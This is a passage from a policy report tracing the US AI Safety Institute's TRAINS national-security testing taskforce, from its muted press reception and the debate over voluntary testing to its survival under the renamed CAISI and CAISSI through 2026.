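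He could not name anyone who had planned this, so his account is an informed observer's interpretation and not evidence of a decision. He told the audience that he was describing the strategy, not endorsing it. The strategy's success does not show that the danger was invented, since a real risk can also be politically useful. In mid-2025, Knight knew of some tests showing that models without proper safeguards could cause significant harm, but of none showing that AI added enough to what people could already find elsewhere to justify extreme precautions.

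Reich thought the emphasis on security might help AISI survive the change of government. He called its fairly narrow focus "a helpful feature", because the Trump administration had as much reason as Biden's to worry about biological weapons and automated cyberattacks, and could use the same technical staff to study them. When he spoke, he knew of no deliberate decision to cut the institute. He worried more that the administration's general dismissals of recently hired federal employees would gut it by accident.

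A member of the audience agreed that national security had given AI safety more stable political support than the alternatives, but suggested that it might be worse for users' privacy. Another drawback, by Reich's own ideals, was that the taskforce tested models partly in secret to keep American technology out of adversaries' hands. He wanted AI safety to develop as an open science, with researchers sharing their best tests across borders, and he warned against presenting it as "first and foremost" a matter of geopolitics.

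## Press and policy reaction, and what became of the taskforce

The launch of TRAINS drew little coverage and almost no comment. Most journalists who wrote about AISI that week focused on the San Francisco convening or what Trump would do to the institute once he took office. Those who mentioned the taskforce mostly paraphrased the press release.

### What reporters wrote about TRAINS

TIME gave the taskforce one paragraph in a long story about the convening. It covered the members, the chair and the areas of risk, but slightly distorted the release by describing a "particular focus" on those areas, which the release had offered as examples, adding "and more". Two other paragraphs covered the race to build more powerful AI. That week a commission advising Congress on China had proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AI that could match people at every mental task, and the Chinese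 company DeepSeek had announced a rival to OpenAI's o1.

The San Francisco Chronicle's story, which Government Technology republished, described the taskforce in one sentence near the end without naming it. The Chronicle reported that AISI planned to bring together the defence and energy departments and others to study how to test AI in areas such as cybersecurity and "for military uses". But AISI had already formed the taskforce, and a reader could have wrongly concluded that the group would test AI for the Pentagon.

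The trade press covered the taskforce as a story in its own right. MeriTalk, Defense One and Government Technology's *Federal Task Force to Identify Implications of Evolving AI* summarized the press release, and MeriTalk and Defense One quoted Raimondo's statement at length. Only Defense One is known to have added a judgement, in two closing paragraphs about AISI's future. The law firm Hunton told its clients about TRAINS in *Agencies Focus on National Security and AI Directives Pursuant to Executive Orders*, but treated it as one of many measures that agencies were rushing out before the change of administration.

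The Associated Press did not mention TRAINS. Its reporters O'Brien and Ortutay wrote about deepfakes, human extinction and Trump's plans. Kelly did not mention the taskforce either in a statement about AISI that Axios published that week.

Reporters had little to follow up, since AISI had announced no budget, first model or schedule for the taskforce.

### Trump's pledge and the institute's future

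Defense One wrote that "doubt surrounds the future of the AISI" because Trump intended to repeal Biden's 2023 order. TIME and the Associated Press expressed similar uncertainty. Trump had not explained what he disliked about the order or what he would do with the institute, and his transition team did not answer emails from the Associated Press.

Repealing Biden's order would not by itself close AISI, and a new commerce secretary could close the institute with or without the order. Defense One and *Navigating Trump's AI Strategy* (Haven, 2024) both traced AISI to the order, which made it seem that repeal would remove the institute's basis.

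Heather West, a senior fellow at the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, expected AISI's technical work to continue. She told the Associated Press there was "no reason to believe that we'll be doing a 180" and that the two sides' policies already overlapped despite the rhetoric. Trump's first term partly supports her view. He signed the first presidential order on AI in 2019 and, shortly before leaving office, another promoting "trustworthy" AI in government. Biden's administration kept both policies. But those orders dealt with research and the government's own use of AI, and they predated ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence of how Trump would treat an office that tested companies' models.

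The Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group whose members include Google, repeated the release's description of TRAINS almost word for word and called the taskforce a starting point for more important work (SIIA, 2024). It then asked Congress to authorise a permanent federal body for AI safety and security, and named two bills that would do so, the Senate's Future of AI Innovation Act and the House's AI Advancement and Reliability Act.

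SIIA argued that without such a body the United States would give up leadership to other countries. It also hoped that federal action would prevent state laws that might bring "onerous regulations and liability risk". California's legislature had passed a bill that year that would have required some testing of the largest models, but the governor vetoed it. Other groups backed by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft also wanted Congress to preserve AISI, which could not compel companies to do anything, and liked its focus on voluntary standards, according to O'Brien and Ortutay.

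Republicans objected mainly to Biden's order. Trump's campaign platform called the order "dangerous" and said it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". TIME, the Associated Press and the Chronicle quoted no Republican who wanted to close AISI or objected to TRAINS. The Chronicle quoted one Republican, Senator Todd Young, who told the convening by video that "global collaboration is essential".

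The complaint about innovation was fairly weak against AISI, because the institute made no rules. It was stronger against the order's compulsory reporting. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) noted that many people had criticised the use of the Defense Production Act to make companies share test results. The ideological complaint fitted AISI better, since Kelly had said in August that its idea of safety included bias and discrimination. It hardly applied to TRAINS, which was set up to study weapons, cyberattacks and threats to infrastructure.

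Haven, who had worked on elections and conflicts at Meta, therefore advised the international Network to concentrate on catastrophic risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and to give less priority to bias and fairness, which Trump and his adviser Elon Musk had both denounced. Musk had warned for years that AI could be catastrophic, and Haven expected him to have great influence on Trump's AI policy. But he was also about to lead a drive to cut government spending, so his influence could have helped or hurt AISI. Haven did not discuss TRAINS, but the taskforce already had the focus she recommended.

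### Whether testing should stay voluntary

TRAINS could test unreleased models only if companies agreed. Two prominent calls for compulsory rules came in the same few weeks, although neither was about the taskforce.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei told a panel at the convening, in answer to a question, that "we absolutely have to make testing mandatory", but that "we have to be really careful about how we do it", according to the Chronicle. He had just been discussing bioterrorism, cyberattacks and the loss of control over increasingly autonomous systems. Anthropic was already letting both AISI and the nuclear weapons agency test its models, so a legal duty would have fallen more heavily on competitors that did not. That is a reason not to treat his view as typical of the industry's, though it doesn't make him wrong.

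The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, responded to Biden's memorandum 23 days before the launch. In the *FLI Statement on White House National Security Memorandum* (2024), its policy specialist Hamza Chaudhry welcomed the larger role for AISI but said it was "vital" to move from voluntary commitments to mandatory ones. He also warned against a purely competitive approach and wanted the United States to work with strategic rivals as well as allies. The TRAINS release instead emphasized American leadership and adversaries.

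In March 2025, Brookings argued for keeping tests voluntary, using NIST's work on facial recognition as its model. Since 2017, NIST has ranked voluntarily submitted algorithms by how accurately they identify people of different sexes, ages and racial backgrounds. Buyers can use the rankings to compare products, which gives developers a reason to take part and improve. Brookings thought a similar service for frontier models would give companies the right financial incentives.

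*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, a 2024 paper from Stanford's Hoover Institution by Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, described legal liability as another source of pressure. Courts often rely on expert analyses and industry standards, even non-binding ones, when deciding whether a company behaved reasonably. If an AI safety institute found that a product's catastrophic risks far outweighed its usefulness, the maker could face liability large enough to bankrupt it.

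Both mechanisms depend on publication, because a buyer cannot compare secret scores and a court would have trouble relying on an analysis that only cleared staff may read. The mechanisms could therefore work for the tests AISI published, but much less well for the classified testing TRAINS was meant to coordinate.

### The capability problem

The Hoover paper does not mention TRAINS, although it came out the month after the launch and one of its authors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had spoken at the convening. It credits the memorandum with creating a "complex interagency process" in which AISI is "a kind of hub".

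Zelikow and colleagues distinguished testing whether a company's product is safe from finding out what an enemy could do with AI. An enemy might train its own model on military or criminal data, or retrain a public one to do harm. To understand that threat, testers must bring out dangerous abilities, and may have to build models that have them. Zelikow and colleagues wrote that governments did not have the technical teams or infrastructure for this work. They saw signs of a build-up at Oak Ridge and perhaps Lawrence Livermore, two of the laboratories in TRAINS.

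This problem is more serious for the taskforce than any in the press coverage. A coordinating group can help agencies share what they have, but it can't supply expertise or computers that none of them has. The paper was more encouraging about politics, predicting that the Trump administration would "at the very least" reaffirm the memorandum's mission of evaluating threats.

### From AISI to CAISI

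AISI kept working through the transition. It published its tests of OpenAI's o1 model on 18 December 2024, and NIST issued a second draft of its guidance on preventing misuse on 15 January 2025. A Brookings survey of the institute's work two months later included both but left out TRAINS.

Trump repealed Biden's order in January 2025 and told officials to review, within 180 days, everything the government had done under it. Kelly left in February. That month Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who chaired the House's AI task force, promised to reintroduce a bill giving the institute a basis in law. In June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established AISI as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still within NIST. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, *Commerce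 Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

West's prediction therefore held up well for security testing, but the doubters were right that the institute would not keep its Biden-era form. SIIA was also right to worry, because Lutnick could remake the institute on his own authority.

TRAINS also survived. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) described CAISI as the government's central hub for testing models and the taskforce's leader. A slide listed the current members as CAISI, Energy, Homeland Security (including CISA), the Pentagon, the NSA and NIH, essentially the founding members. On 4 May, NIST added a note to the original press release saying that TRAINS had "continued to expand" and included participants from more than ten agencies.

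The two documents are hard to reconcile. Several agencies may have joined that spring, or NIST may have counted parts of departments separately, or "participants" may be a looser category than "members". The note gives the size of the group but does not name any model that TRAINS had tested or any risk that it had found.

In the same month, leading American AI companies agreed to let the government evaluate their models before release, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The administration did not disclose the details. NIST confirms that leading companies work with the centre voluntarily before deployment, so evaluation still depended on their consent, an arrangement that Amodei and the Future of Life Institute wanted to end.

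The DeepLearning.AI article also describes TRAINS as a new taskforce that would evaluate the companies' models itself. TRAINS was already a year and a half old, and NIST described its role more narrowly that spring, as a group of experts who gave feedback on evaluations, so the article is not good evidence that TRAINS had become a testing body.

### Fewer public results

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order on AI security. A week later The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government implemented the order. Security agencies would run a classified process instead. Mahasenan's *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (2026) gave national security as the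 reason.

These are minor outlets, but the Associated Press later confirmed the main point. In *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an AP story published by ABC News, Garance Burke wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that in August Congress had begun asking why. The Standing's statement that CAISI had published more than 40 evaluations appears to be a mistake, since NIST's figure was for evaluations completed. Neither account shows how many involved TRAINS.

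Some work continued despite the halt. NIST's website has a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a model the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, and lists an item on that model's successor, which came out in August. The centre has since asked for comments on draft guidance about measuring "uplift", meaning how much an AI system adds to what a person could do without it. The restriction seems to have applied mainly to American companies' models, which would also be the ones covered by voluntary agreements.

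In August the administration finished a voluntary framework for testing AI models. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that Trump's order asked companies to show the government powerful new models before release. The White House had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A classified process run by security agencies could give TRAINS's members much more to do or bypass the taskforce, and outsiders cannot tell which without seeing the framework.

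### The White House takes a larger part

By October 2026 CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Burke reported that the centre had lost staff, had no permanent director and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The administration had hired a director in April and dismissed him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months.

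On 4 October Trump announced a new "Super Intelligence Force", with the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, as one of its leaders (Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*). The group is easily confused with TRAINS because both bring federal agencies together to deal with AI risks. Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that Trump had asked the group to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, critical infrastructure organisations and civil society. It was to work for 120 days and make recommendations to the president. At its first meeting, on 15 October, it set up protocols, committees and a study of risks, according to Reuters' *US’s AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026).

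The membership also differs. Geller found no role in the new force for CISA, a founding member of TRAINS, while Clayton's office was not an original member of TRAINS.

No known account of the new force mentions TRAINS or describes the force as responsible for testing models. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that the Commerce Department still managed the voluntary reviews, which the government had used for top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. There is no public evidence that the force replaced TRAINS or changed TRAINS's role, though the force's recommendations could still do so. Scott Kupor, one of the force's leaders, told Curi that it might propose dividing AI regulation among several agencies.

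A change in who supervises CAISSI may matter more to the taskforce. On 12 October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told Burke that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics feared that it might alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others thought closer ties could bring the centre more attention and money.

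None of these reports identifies who chairs TRAINS. If its chairs now answer to the White House in practice, the taskforce may have gained the authority over other agencies that it lacked at its founding, but this is speculation. In late November NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* listed coordination with Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies among CAISSI's duties, but did not mention TRAINS.
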